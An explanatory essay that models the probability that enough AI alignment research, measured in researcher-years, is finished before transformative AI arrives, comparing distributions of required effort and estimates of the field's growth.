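# Computing the probability that enough alignment research is done before transformative AI arrives

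## The question and the three inputs

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims and behaviour match what people intend. Many researchers in the field think it must be solved before companies build AI far more capable than people, because building such AI without knowing how to align it may be a mistake that can't be undone. Nobody knows how much research is needed or how much time is left, so any answer to whether the research will be done in time should be a probability, which a fairly short calculation can produce.

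The deadline in this calculation is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The unit of work is the researcher-year, which is one year of full-time alignment work by one researcher of a stated standard.

As a base case, suppose that researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work so far, that this total grows by 20% a year, and that transformative AI arrives in five years. The total will then be 10,000 × 1.2⁵, or about 24,900 researcher-years. If the middle estimate of the total needed, including past work, is 70,000 researcher-years, about 36% of the work will be done by then.

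But the estimate of 70,000 researcher-years could be much too high or much too low. If the research takes only 20,000, the field finishes with more than a year to spare, so the probability of finishing in time is above zero. The 36% figure is the share of the estimated 70,000 researcher-years that would be completed, not the probability of finishing. Calculating that probability requires estimating how likely the smaller totals are.

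### Where the base case comes from

The figures are adapted from Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), which tries to place alignment on a scale of difficulty from trivial, through steam engines and the Apollo program, to impossible. Dearnaley counts work from 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early treatise on "friendly" AI. He includes anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, weighted by the share of time they spend on it.

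He used language models to estimate the total. He ran Claude and ChatGPT several times, and they worked largely from Stephen McAleese's head-count of the field. Some of the resulting ranges did not overlap, and he could not find out why. He took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, added a little for theoretical work on how neural networks learn, and arrived at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two numbers, a natural midpoint for such a wide range) is about 10,000.

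The evidence for the amount of research required is even weaker. Dearnaley has what he calls a gut feeling that the field is about 10% done, or maybe 20% excluding the laborious detail work that AI might soon do under supervision. Given the 10,000 researcher-years done so far, the total would be 100,000 at 10% and 50,000 at 20%. The base case uses 70,000, close to the geometric mean. This is a little optimistic, since the 20% figure leaves out the detail work. If that work is included, 100,000 is probably the better figure.

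The growth rate is McAleese's, as Dearnaley reports it. The five years are more a planning date than a forecast, because Dearnaley assumes that perhaps 5 to 20 years remain and would like alignment finished within five. He calculates that the field would go from 10% done to about 25%, or from 20% to about 50%. He concludes that alignment will very likely not be done in time, but doesn't calculate a probability.

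### The three inputs and the model

The required effort, R, is the total number of researcher-years at which alignment would count as solved. It is a fixed number that nobody knows. The cumulative effort, E(t), is the total number of researcher-years done up to t years from now, so E(0) is the work already done, and E(5) is 24,900 in the base case. The arrival date, T, is the number of years from now until transformative AI arrives, which is also unknown.

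A probability distribution gives the values an unknown quantity might take and how likely each one is. The table shows an invented distribution for R with five equally likely values, which is far cruder than any a forecaster would use.

| Required effort R (researcher-years) | Chance of this value | Chance that R is at most this value |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 40,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 70,000 | 20% | 60% |
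| 120,000 | 20% | 80% |
| 250,000 | 20% | 100% |

The median is 70,000, meaning R is equally likely to be above or below that value. The right-hand column gives the cumulative distribution function, which is the chance that R is at most a given amount of effort. At 24,900 it is 20%, because only the smallest of the five jobs fits within that much work. On this made-up distribution, the chance of finishing in five years is therefore 20%.

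The arrival date has a distribution too, the timeline distribution. Putting the pieces together gives the model:

Completion probability = P(R ≤ E(T))

In words, this is the chance that the effort required is no greater than the effort done by the time transformative AI arrives. Since the arrival date T is uncertain, we calculate the chance that the effort done by each possible date is enough, then average those chances, weighting each by the probability of that date.

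Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 5 or 15 years. Total research effort by those dates is about 17,300, 24,900 and 154,000 researcher-years. Under the invented distribution, the chances that this is enough are 0%, 20% and 80%, which average about 33%. The median arrival time is still five years, but the result is well above the 20% we would get if AI were certain to arrive in five years. Most of the 33% comes from the 15-year case.

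Parts of this calculation have appeared since 2014, when Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled uncertain difficulty in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) added an uncertain deadline and suggested measuring effort in researcher-years adjusted for relevance. Both models compare the marginal value of work at different points and don't give the probability of finishing. The online calculator that he and Daniel Dewey presented in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015) also estimates a marginal value, the value of joining the field. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021) combines an uncertain research requirement with an uncertain arrival date to find the best rate of spending. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*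 (2022) doesn't use distributions. It starts from a 50% risk of catastrophe if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived immediately and subtracts about one percentage point for each year of research, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) averages fully over arrival dates, but uses an S-shaped curve of success instead of the single threshold in the model above.

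### What to settle before choosing numbers

A median of 70,000 researcher-years can be interpreted only if we know what the research is supposed to achieve. McAleese suggests calling alignment solved when the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) instead considers the problem solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents, have avoided losing control to AI, and can safely get the main benefits those agents can provide. He deliberately leaves out stricter requirements, such as knowing how to go on safely to the most powerful systems possible, or keeping up with a competitor who takes no precautions.

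Some standards for "enough" research are lower. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, concentrates on the point at which AI can safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Someone who adopts that standard should expect a much smaller R, but also needs to explain how the automated research would finish the work. Dearnaley's standard is higher. It requires enough work to get past most of the extreme risk from early superintelligence, so that people could trust such a system to learn human values for itself. The base case uses both his definition and his numbers, so it would be a mistake to keep the 70,000 while substituting Carlsmith's or McAleese's standard.

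The completion probability differs from the probability that things turn out well, because a solution that is in time by one of these definitions may still come too late to help. Carlsmith points out that one developer could solve the problem, as he defines it, while a rogue AI is already loose or while more reckless developers hold most of the power.

The deadline needs the same care, because forecasters predict dates for quite different events. Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, uses the point at which AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose it because plans generally need to produce results before then, and in an interview recorded in July 2026 he called it "the deadline for alignment". A commenter on the essay objected that milestones of this kind are vague and could come years apart. Ord agreed,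 but saw no precise milestone that could replace it. He replied that one could forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but would then need a second forecast to connect that date with the one that matters for alignment.

In the interview, Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. The economy could therefore be transformed long after the date by which alignment has to work, and using the later date as T would overstate how much time researchers have.

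Developers need lead time to test a finished method, build it into their systems and see that others adopt it. If this takes L years, the research must be complete L years before the deadline, so the condition becomes R ≤ E(T − L). The base case sets L to zero, which keeps the first version of the calculation simple but is hard to defend as realistic. Setting L to two years instead would leave only the first three years of further research and reduce the effort that counts from 24,900 to about 17,300.

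Finally, effort done and effort required have to be in the same unit. Dearnaley's essay also reports a stricter count of past work, covering only people whose official job is full-time safety research. That count comes to between 5,000 and 7,500 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 6,100. It is a reasonable count, but entering 6,100 as the effort done while keeping 70,000 as the effort required would mix units, because the 70,000 came from dividing the broader count by Dearnaley's percentages.

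After five years of 20% growth, the total is now about 15,200 researcher-years, which is 22% of the median requirement instead of 36%. Effort passes 70,000 in 13.4 years instead of 10.7. On the invented distribution in the table, the chance of being finished in five years falls from 20% to zero. These figures changed because the work done and the work required are in different units, not because alignment became harder. Converting the requirement as well fixes this. If 10,000 researcher-years on the broad count correspond to 6,100 on the strict one, then 70,000 correspond to 42,700, and the field is as far along as before.

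A similar slip is to compare only the new work, 14,900 researcher-years over the five years, with a requirement that includes the old.

### What the model assumes

The model treats alignment as completely unsolved until total research reaches R researcher-years, and as completely solved from then on. Cotton-Barratt made the same simplification in 2014. It is less unrealistic than it looks, because nobody knows the value of R. If probability is spread over a wide range of possible values, the chance of success rises gradually as research accumulates, even though each possible threshold is sharp.

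Some people reject the idea of a threshold. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to a marriage or to relations between states, which need constant attention and are never finished. One commenter replied that an automated system able to do all that managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. Even without that reply, the model still works if R means only the work needed for adequate safety when transformative AI arrives, and excludes the upkeep afterwards.

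A harder objection comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If he is right, research that falls short of R is still quite valuable, but an all-or-nothing rule gives it no credit.

The model also treats effort as interchangeable, so a thousand people working for one year count the same as ten people working for a century. When Dewey and Cotton-Barratt released their calculator, a commenter objected that nine women cannot make a baby in a month, and the reply conceded that the tool ignored the difference between work that people can share and work that has to happen in sequence. Timing also matters. McAleese expects research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will have a better idea of which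 AI techniques a superintelligence will use.

According to Dearnaley, much of the thinking before late 2022 concerned systems trained by trial and error alone, and several of the worries from that period do not apply to language models. Some of the 10,000 researcher-years may therefore be worth little. But if the total grows by 20% a year, it doubles in under four years, so about half of all alignment work is recent and less affected by this problem.

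The last assumption is that the inputs are independent, so learning the arrival date would not change the distribution of R or the path of effort. This is probably false, and the resulting errors go in different directions. If transformative AI comes soon, it will likely resemble today's systems, so today's research will fit it better and R may be smaller. On the other hand, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that a later date gives people more time to understand the problem better. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?* adds that the final rise in AI capabilities is likely to be slower if it starts later, which would make it easier for institutions to respond.

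Effort may also depend on the arrival date. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a period shortly before the deadline in which funders can see it coming and spend most of what they have left. Dropping the independence assumption requires a separate distribution of R, and perhaps a separate path of effort, for each arrival date. These would be hard to estimate, since even the single estimate of R in the base case started as a gut feeling.

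## The distribution of required effort

In the base case, the chance that 24,900 researcher-years will be enough depends on how much probability lies at or below that figure, which is well under the median requirement of 70,000. To calculate that chance, a forecaster has to choose not only a median but also a spread (how far off the central estimate could plausibly be) and a shape (how the probability falls off on either side of it).

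### Estimating the centre from past projects

One way to guess how much work an unfinished project will take is to look at finished ones. Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Dearnaley assigns person-years to the scale's three middle marks (steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP), using rough estimates that he had a Claude model research.

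| Project | Period | Person-years | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only |
| Apollo | 1903–1972 | About 3.5 million | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, except the separate Soviet program |
| P versus NP | 1971 to now | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in all | Work on whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve |

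The total for P versus NP depends on a guess, which Dearnaley calls very arbitrary, about how far mathematicians have got. It is about as large as the total for steam-engine safety, but few people are able to work on P versus NP, so extra money wouldn't speed up the work much.

Dearnaley then compares where each project stood after about 10,000 person-years, the amount of work alignment has had so far. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was nearly complete. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team in the United States had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and was starting to design a better missile. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry was. He concludes that alignment will probably take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, unless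 it needs a conceptual breakthrough of the kind P versus NP seems to need. He doubts that it does but can't rule it out.

That leaves a wide range. The geometric mean of 21,000 (the middle of the steam-engine range) and 3.5 million is about 270,000, nearly four times the base-case median.

There are several reasons not to rely on these comparisons. The steam-engine count covers only safety, but the Apollo count covers everything because Dearnaley saw no clean way to separate safety from the rest of rocketry. Most of the steam-engine count is also routine labour. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, and the development of thermodynamics for only 500 to 1,200. Without the inspectors, the total is between 2,600 and 9,500, which alignment research has already passed. Researchers in the 2020s, with computers and instant publication, also presumably achieve more in a year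 than researchers did in 1870. And two of the three projects are on the list because they succeeded, so we can learn little from it about problems that people worked on and never solved.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes a different objection, that engineers could learn from the failures of early steam engines but the developers of a superintelligence may not survive theirs. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall. One commenter replied that "as hard as the steam engine" can mean either the same total effort or the same kind of safety problem, and that Olah's scale makes most sense as a scale of total effort, with an axis one could crudely relabel in person-hours.

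R measures effort, so the reply is right about how to read the scale. But the objection still affects the number. Engineers who can learn from burst boilers need less research than people who must find every fault beforehand, so alignment could take much more work than steam-engine safety even if the two are otherwise similar.

### Estimating it from the share already done

The base case takes its median from Dearnaley's feeling that the field is 10% to 20% done. Its advantage over the historical comparisons is that the disputed head-count cancels out. If the field has done a share s of the required work, the requirement is E(0)/s. Total effort grows by a factor of 2.49 in five years, so the chance of finishing in that time is the chance that s is already at least 1/2.49, or about 40%.

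Dearnaley is "rather certain" that the field is not around 40% done. Steam-engine safety and Apollo both needed a great deal of labour near the end, and he expects alignment to have a similar stage, in which researchers basically know what to do but spend years reducing the chance of failure. He is sure the field hasn't reached that stage. If "rather certain" means 90% or 95%, his completion probability for the base case should be 10% or 5%, though he doesn't calculate it himself.

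This also gives a spread. For a quantity that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the convenient measure is the log standard deviation, σ, which is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the requirement lies between a low and a high value can estimate it as

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

The central 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so if steam-engine safety and Apollo mark the ends of a 90% range, σ is about 1.6. If they mark the ends of an 80% range, the width is 2.56 standard deviations and σ is about 2.0. Dearnaley's near-certainty about the 40% mark implies a much smaller σ, between about 0.85 and 1.1 if the median remaining effort is 60,000 researcher-years.

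The comparison below uses one value of σ from each side of these estimates. With σ = 0.7, there is a 90% chance that the remaining work lies between 19,000 and 190,000 researcher-years. With σ = 1.8, the 90% range is 3,100 to 1.2 million. The smaller σ suits someone who trusts their sense of how far along the field is, but the larger one is probably more suitable for a gut feeling about a problem nobody has solved before.

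### Four shapes

Suppose that every researcher-year has the same chance of completing the solution, and that we know this chance. The remaining work then has an exponential distribution. If its median is 60,000 researcher-years, the chance that y more researcher-years are enough is

P(remaining work ≤ y) = 1 − 2^(−y / 60,000)

Under this distribution, the median amount of work remaining stays at 60,000 however much researchers have done without finishing, so past failure is no evidence about how much remains. That would be reasonable for a random search through a space of known size, but nobody knows the size of the space alignment researchers are searching.

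If the chance per researcher-year is constant but unknown, the result is a Pareto distribution. Call the unknown rate λ. The chance of having no solution after x researcher-years is e^(−λx). Now average this over all possible rates, weighting each rate in proportion to λ^(α−1), which favours no particular scale. The average is proportional to 1/x^α. Given that 10,000 researcher-years have not been enough, the chance that the requirement is at most x is

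P(R ≤ x) = 1 − (10,000 / x)^α

The number α controls how quickly the probability falls off. A median of 70,000 requires α = ln 2 / ln 7, or about 0.36. Under this distribution, as long as the research is unfinished, the median requirement is seven times the effort already spent. If the field reaches 24,900 researcher-years without finishing, the median rises to about 174,000.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) gives this derivation as one of three justifications for using a Pareto. The paper forecasts when researchers will have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Cotton-Barratt reached the same shape for research problems in general by a different argument. Someone who knows nothing about a problem's difficulty has no more reason to expect a difficulty near 1,000 than one near a million, so their distribution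 should look the same whatever unit they measure in. Only power laws have this property, and cutting off the part of a power law that past failure has ruled out leaves a Pareto.

The argument doesn't determine α, which strongly affects the result. Giving every rate λ equal weight, much as in Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown probability from past trials, makes α equal to 1. The median requirement is then only 20,000 researcher-years, and the chance of finishing in five years is 60%. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of solved problems.

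Tom Davidson faced a similar difficulty when he forecast AGI for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He rejected Laplace's rule because its 50% chance of success on the first trial is implausibly high, and he used past technologies to choose a lower starting chance. When he measured progress in researcher-years, he counted each 1% increase in the running total as one trial, because he was uncertain about even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. Counting trials this way gives the Pareto distribution if the chance of success per trial is known. At α = 0.36, each 1% increase in total alignment effort has about a 0.35% chance of completing the required research.

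Cotton-Barratt himself had doubts about the Pareto distribution. It gives a real chance of success at every moment, even though researchers may be confident that they are not close. It also assumes that the problem has a solution. A reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wasn't really defending it, and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen.

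He preferred a cruder approximation. He supposes that a very uncertain person's beliefs, drawn on a logarithmic scale, form a smooth, wide hump with a single peak. Over most of its width the hump is nearly flat, so he replaces it with a box. This is the log-uniform distribution, which needs a lowest and a highest plausible requirement. With 10,000 as the lowest, a median of 70,000 puts the highest at 490,000, and the formula is

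P(R ≤ x) = ln(x / 10,000) / ln(490,000 / 10,000)

Between the box's lower and upper limits, every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, here 18 percentage points. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over its central range. He also thinks people will find it easier to name an upper limit than an α.

As a rough test, he suggests that somebody is ignorant enough to use this shape if they give no more than a 30% chance to any range from X to 10X. The 30% is adjustable, and he means the test to apply to beliefs from before work began. Even so, the box from 10,000 to 490,000 is surprisingly narrow by this standard, since it puts 59% of the probability between 10,000 and 100,000. A box that starts at 10,000 and just passes the test would extend to 21.5 million researcher-years, with a median of about 460,000 and a 12% chance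 of finishing in five years. It is therefore not quite consistent to claim total ignorance while keeping a median of 70,000.

The log-normal distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. It is the natural choice when the requirement is the product of several uncertain factors, such as the number of separate problems, the work each one takes, and the share of that work that researchers will have to redo. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve. For the remaining work,

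P(remaining work ≤ y) = Φ( ln(y / 60,000) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Unlike the Pareto and the log-uniform, the log-normal gives almost no probability to the next few researcher-years of work. It also keeps the spread separate from the median, so a forecaster can change one without disturbing the other.

### The same median in different shapes

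In the next table, every distribution has a median of 70,000 researcher-years in total, or 60,000 remaining, and transformative AI arrives in exactly five years, after 14,900 more researcher-years of work.

| Distribution | Finished within 1 year | Finished within 5 years | Needs more work than Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 0.7 | Under 0.0001% | 2% | About 0% |
| Exponential over remaining work | 2% | 16% | About 0% |
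| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 1.8 | 3% | 22% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 490,000 | 5% | 23% | 0% |
| Pareto, α = 0.36 | 6% | 28% | 12% |

The chance of finishing in five years ranges from 2% to 28%, although every row has the same median. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work, pointed out the same effect. A Pareto distribution gives more reason to prepare for the near term than a less skewed one with the same median. It also gives the highest chance that the problem is bigger than Apollo, because it moves probability from the middle to both extremes.

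Only the probability assigned to totals between 10,000 and 24,900 researcher-years counts towards finishing in five years. Whether a hard version of alignment would take 500,000 researcher-years or 5 million therefore makes no difference to the answer, but whether an easy version would take 20,000 or 30,000 makes a large one. The 24,900 limit falls within the range for steam-engine safety, 15,000 to 30,000. In the base case, asking whether alignment will be finished in time is therefore close to asking whether it is only as hard as making steam engines safe, which Dearnaley finds "a bit implausible".

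A wider spread raises the chance of finishing here only because the work done by the deadline is less than the median required effort. When the work done exceeds the median, a wider spread lowers the chance. If transformative AI took 15 years to arrive, the field would have done 154,000 researcher-years of work, and the chance of finishing would be 89% under the narrow log-normal, 69% under the wide one and 62% under the Pareto.

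The narrow log-normal is also proportionally the most sensitive to the choice of median. Raising the median to 100,000 to include the laborious detail work lowers the Pareto result from 28% to 24%, the wide log-normal from 22% to 16%, and the narrow log-normal from 2.3% to 0.5%.

Davidson argues that his choice of distribution makes little difference to his AGI forecasts, and that the inputs to it matter much more. The table partly supports this. Three different shapes, the wide log-normal, the log-uniform and the Pareto, give probabilities between 22% and 28%, while changing only the spread of the log-normal moves the probability from 22% to 2%.

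The one-year column helps check any choice of shape. The Pareto implies a 6% chance that researchers finish alignment within the next twelve months, and few people in the field would put it that high. Cotton-Barratt allows that we can often see that a solution isn't imminent, but he thinks this matters little for his purpose, which is to compare the value of extra work on different problems. It matters much more here, because with a five-year deadline the answer depends only on the near end of the distribution.

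His warning about problems with a fixed component also applies here. If part of a task is repetitive and predictable and the rest is of unknown difficulty, the whole task takes at least as much work as the predictable part. Dearnaley expects alignment to have such a part. Suppose the predictable part takes 10,000 researcher-years, the low estimate for boiler inspection, and the rest of the remaining work has a median of 50,000 and a σ of 1.8. The chance of finishing in five years then falls from 22% to 10%. If the predictable part takes 15,000, the chance falls to zero.

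For alignment, the Pareto and log-uniform distributions probably put too much weight just above the current level of effort. A log-normal distribution over the remaining work seems easier to defend. A σ of 0.85, at the confident end of Dearnaley's view, gives a 5% chance of finishing in five years, and a σ of 1.8 gives 22%. I would not put much trust in an estimate more precise than that range.

### Removing what past work has ruled out

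Every distribution in the table assigns zero probability to requirements below the 10,000 researcher-years already done. A forecaster may instead start with a distribution for total effort as it might have looked before any work was done. For example, a log-normal with a median of 70,000 researcher-years and a σ of 1.8 gives a 28% chance that the requirement is at most 24,900. But 14 of those 28 percentage points come from requirements below 10,000, and alignment would already be finished if it had needed so little work.

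Conditioning on non-completion removes those cases and rescales the rest so that the probabilities again sum to one:

P(R ≤ 24,900, given R > 10,000) = (28.3% − 14.0%) / (100% − 14.0%) = 16.6%

The chance of finishing in five years drops from 28% to 17%, and the median requirement rises from 70,000 to about 96,000.

Whether to condition on the field not having finished depends on where the median came from. Dearnaley knew the field hadn't finished when he estimated the share done, so conditioning his estimate on that would count the same evidence twice. To end up with a median of 70,000 after conditioning, a log-normal with the same σ has to start with a median of about 44,000. The chance of finishing in five years is then 22%, in line with the wide log-normal in the table. A median drawn from historical comparisons, such as steam engines, does need conditioning because it doesn't reflect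 how alignment research has gone so far.

Cotton-Barratt attaches a proviso: failure rules out the low values only if researchers would have recognised success. For alignment this is far from certain, since existing methods might already be good enough for a superintelligence without anyone being able to show it. Let q be the chance that researchers would have noticed. The formula becomes

(28.3% − q × 14.0%) / (100% − q × 14.0%)

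The probability is 17% with q = 1, as before, and the original 28% with q = 0. With q = 0.5 it is 23%, including a chance of about 7.5% that the work is already sufficient.

### Learning while the work goes on

Cutting off the low end treats 10,000 researcher-years without a solution as evidence only about the size of the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a solver who can't tell whether an approach has not worked so far because it is flawed or because the problem is hard. The solver pays to open new approaches and divides effort among them. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one produces a breakthrough at a fast rate if the problem is easy and a slow rate if it is hard.

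If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a set time and never return to it. Wu proves that this changes when the solver is uncertain about the difficulty. When a second approach also fails, the solver has more reason to think that the problem is hard, and so less reason to think that the first approach was flawed. The best plan is then to go back and work on both before trying a third.

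As a solver keeps failing, their belief that the problem is hard can rise and then fall. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, half of all approaches are valid, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. Under Wu's formulas, a solver who puts moderate effort into five approaches without success should raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to as much as 72%. If the solver keeps working on the same five without success, the probability falls back towards 50%. By then the most likely explanation is that all five approaches are flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is.

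Wu also derives a formula for the chance of success that depends on how widely the solver searches as well as on total effort. For a problem of known difficulty it reduces to

P(success) = 1 − exp( −νx (1 − e^(−λt/x)) )

Here t is total effort, x is the breadth of the search, ν is the average number of valid approaches per unit of breadth, and λ is the rate at which a valid approach succeeds. When the difficulty is unknown, Wu averages this expression over the easy and hard cases. With ν = 0.2, λ = 1 and ten units of effort, a search of breadth 5 succeeds with probability 58% and a search of breadth 20 with probability 79%, before counting the effort of opening the extra approaches. More effort can't raise the chance of success at breadth 5 above 63%, because there is a 37% chance that the search contains no valid approach.

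If alignment is like this, the work required, R, depends on how researchers divide their effort and is not really a fixed number. A field that crowds into a few popular methods would have a worse chance than its total of researcher-years suggests, and a long record of failure might be better evidence about those methods than about the problem. However, Wu's model is purely theoretical and assumes a single breakthrough that everyone would recognise. Dearnaley expects alignment to be more like air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of precautions until the result is safe enough. Wu's model applies less to the extent that Dearnaley is right.

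### When no work is needed, or no amount is enough

The four shapes assume that alignment needs more work than researchers have done so far and that some finite amount will be enough. A forecaster who doubts either assumption can set aside some probability for each exception. Let p₀ be the chance that no further work is needed and p∞ the chance that no amount would be enough. Then

Completion probability = p₀ + (1 − p₀ − p∞) × (the probability from the chosen shape)

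With p₀ = 5%, p∞ = 10% and the 22% from the wide log-normal, the result is 24%. A positive p₀ means only that existing methods may be good enough, however hard they were to find, so it is compatible with Dearnaley's view that it makes no sense to call alignment trivial after 25 years of unfinished work. A forecaster who has already allowed for unrecognised success through q should set p₀ to zero to avoid counting the same possibility twice.

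Davidson initially assigns a 10% to 20% chance that AGI is impossible. That chance should rise slowly as work continues without success. If we start with a 10% chance that alignment is impossible and use the log-normal over total effort from the conditioning example, 10,000 researcher-years without a solution raise that chance only to 11%. When a reader found this kind of updating hard to follow, Cotton-Barratt replied that people hardly need it in practice. A current best estimate of the chance of impossibility is enough for decisions today.

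With a five-year deadline, p∞ can include problems that are solvable, but not in time. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough that only a few people are equipped to look for, most of the 14,900 researcher-years expected by then will not count towards it. A forecaster who gives this a 30% chance, and assumes that alignment could not be finished in five years in that case, would lower the 22% to about 15%.

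## The path of cumulative effort

The base case assumes that cumulative effort grows by 20% a year, which takes it from 10,000 researcher-years to 24,900 in five years. Nobody can observe this total directly. The 20% comes from a count of researchers at work, so a forecaster has to convert a headcount into cumulative effort.

### From headcount to total effort

Let h(s) be the number of full-time researchers s years from now. Each adds one researcher-year per year, so

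E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds

This is the past total plus the sum of each future year's work. If the headcount starts at h₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, the formula becomes

E(t) = E(0) + h₀ × ((1 + g)ᵗ − 1) / ln(1 + g)

If the field grows 20% a year for five years, the multiplier on h₀ is 8.16, so a field with 1,000 researchers today would do about 8,200 researcher-years of new work.

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley reasons that if the field grows by 20% a year, in five years it will be about two and a half times its present size and will have done about two and a half times as much total work as it has so far. The conclusion about total work is valid only if the headcount also grew by 20% a year in the past. Past work then equals h₀ / ln 1.2, or about 5.5 years of work at today's headcount h₀, and total work grows at the same rate as the headcount.

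Headcount and cumulative effort grow at different rates after the field's growth rate changes. Dearnaley would like the field to grow by 50% a year, which would raise headcount 7.6-fold in five years but cumulative effort only about fourfold. Past work equals 5.5 years of work at today's headcount, because it built up under slower growth. Five years of 50% growth would add another 16.3, bringing the total to 21.7, about four times as much. If the field had always grown by 50% a year, past work would equal only 2.5 years at today's headcount, and the total would also rise 7.6-fold.

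In the base case, the faster path leads to about 39,700 researcher-years. It also puts more of the work near the end. The fifth year supplies 28% of the new work at 20% growth and 38% at 50% growth, so an early deadline removes a larger share of the work on the faster path.

Whether the field could grow that fast depends on what is holding it back. Dearnaley thinks the main constraint is money, and notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, thinks the field is short of people. METR could raise the money to expand but was struggling to hire at salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Business Insider report. Both could be right if beginners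 are plentiful and experienced researchers are scarce.

### Counting the researchers

If a total of 10,000 researcher-years is growing by 20% a year, the field must now be adding 10,000 × ln 1.2, or about 1,820 researcher-years annually. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of Dearnaley's growth rate, estimates a smaller workforce of 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 working on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical group has grown by about 21% a year.

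If the field starts with 10,000 researcher-years of completed work and 1,100 people, and grows by 20% a year, the total reaches about 19,000 researcher-years after five years instead of 24,900. If the amount of work required is distributed log-uniformly between 10,000 and 490,000 researcher-years, the chance of finishing by then falls from 23% to 16%. If only the 600 technical staff do work that counts towards the requirement, the total at 20% growth is 14,900 researcher-years and the chance is 10%.

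The count is rough because McAleese guessed each organisation's size from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. He also used each organisation's current size for every year since its founding, so his count shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought his figure for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. His estimates of the whole field, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of 40% a year, though part of that rise comes from organisations he had missed before.

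Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his estimates for past years upward, and inferred that he was probably undercounting the present by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed some of the revisions to his simpler method. If the reader is right, the true headcount is between 1,650 and 2,200, which includes the 1,820 required in the base case.

A better reason to keep the base case is that the 1,100 is a strict count of staff at safety organisations. It should therefore be paired with the strict count of past work, about 6,100 researcher-years, rather than the broad count of 10,000. Steady 20% growth to a headcount of 1,100 implies about 6,000 researcher-years of past work, close to the strict count. If the broad headcount exceeds the strict one by the same ratio as past work does, it is about 1,800, again close to what the base case requires. This agreement is weaker evidence than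 it looks, because the language models that estimated past work relied largely on McAleese's data. Still, the 19,000 mainly shows the problem with mixing strict and broad counts, and 24,900 remains the more coherent figure.

McAleese's count seems to be the latest for the whole field. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, compared with 31 in his table, though a single organisation is only weak evidence about the field.

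### When researcher-years are unequal

The formula so far counts every researcher-year equally. The simplest correction is to give each group of researchers a weight w and calculate the effective headcount as the sum of w × n over all groups, where n is the number of people in each group. A group working at the stated standard has a weight of 1.

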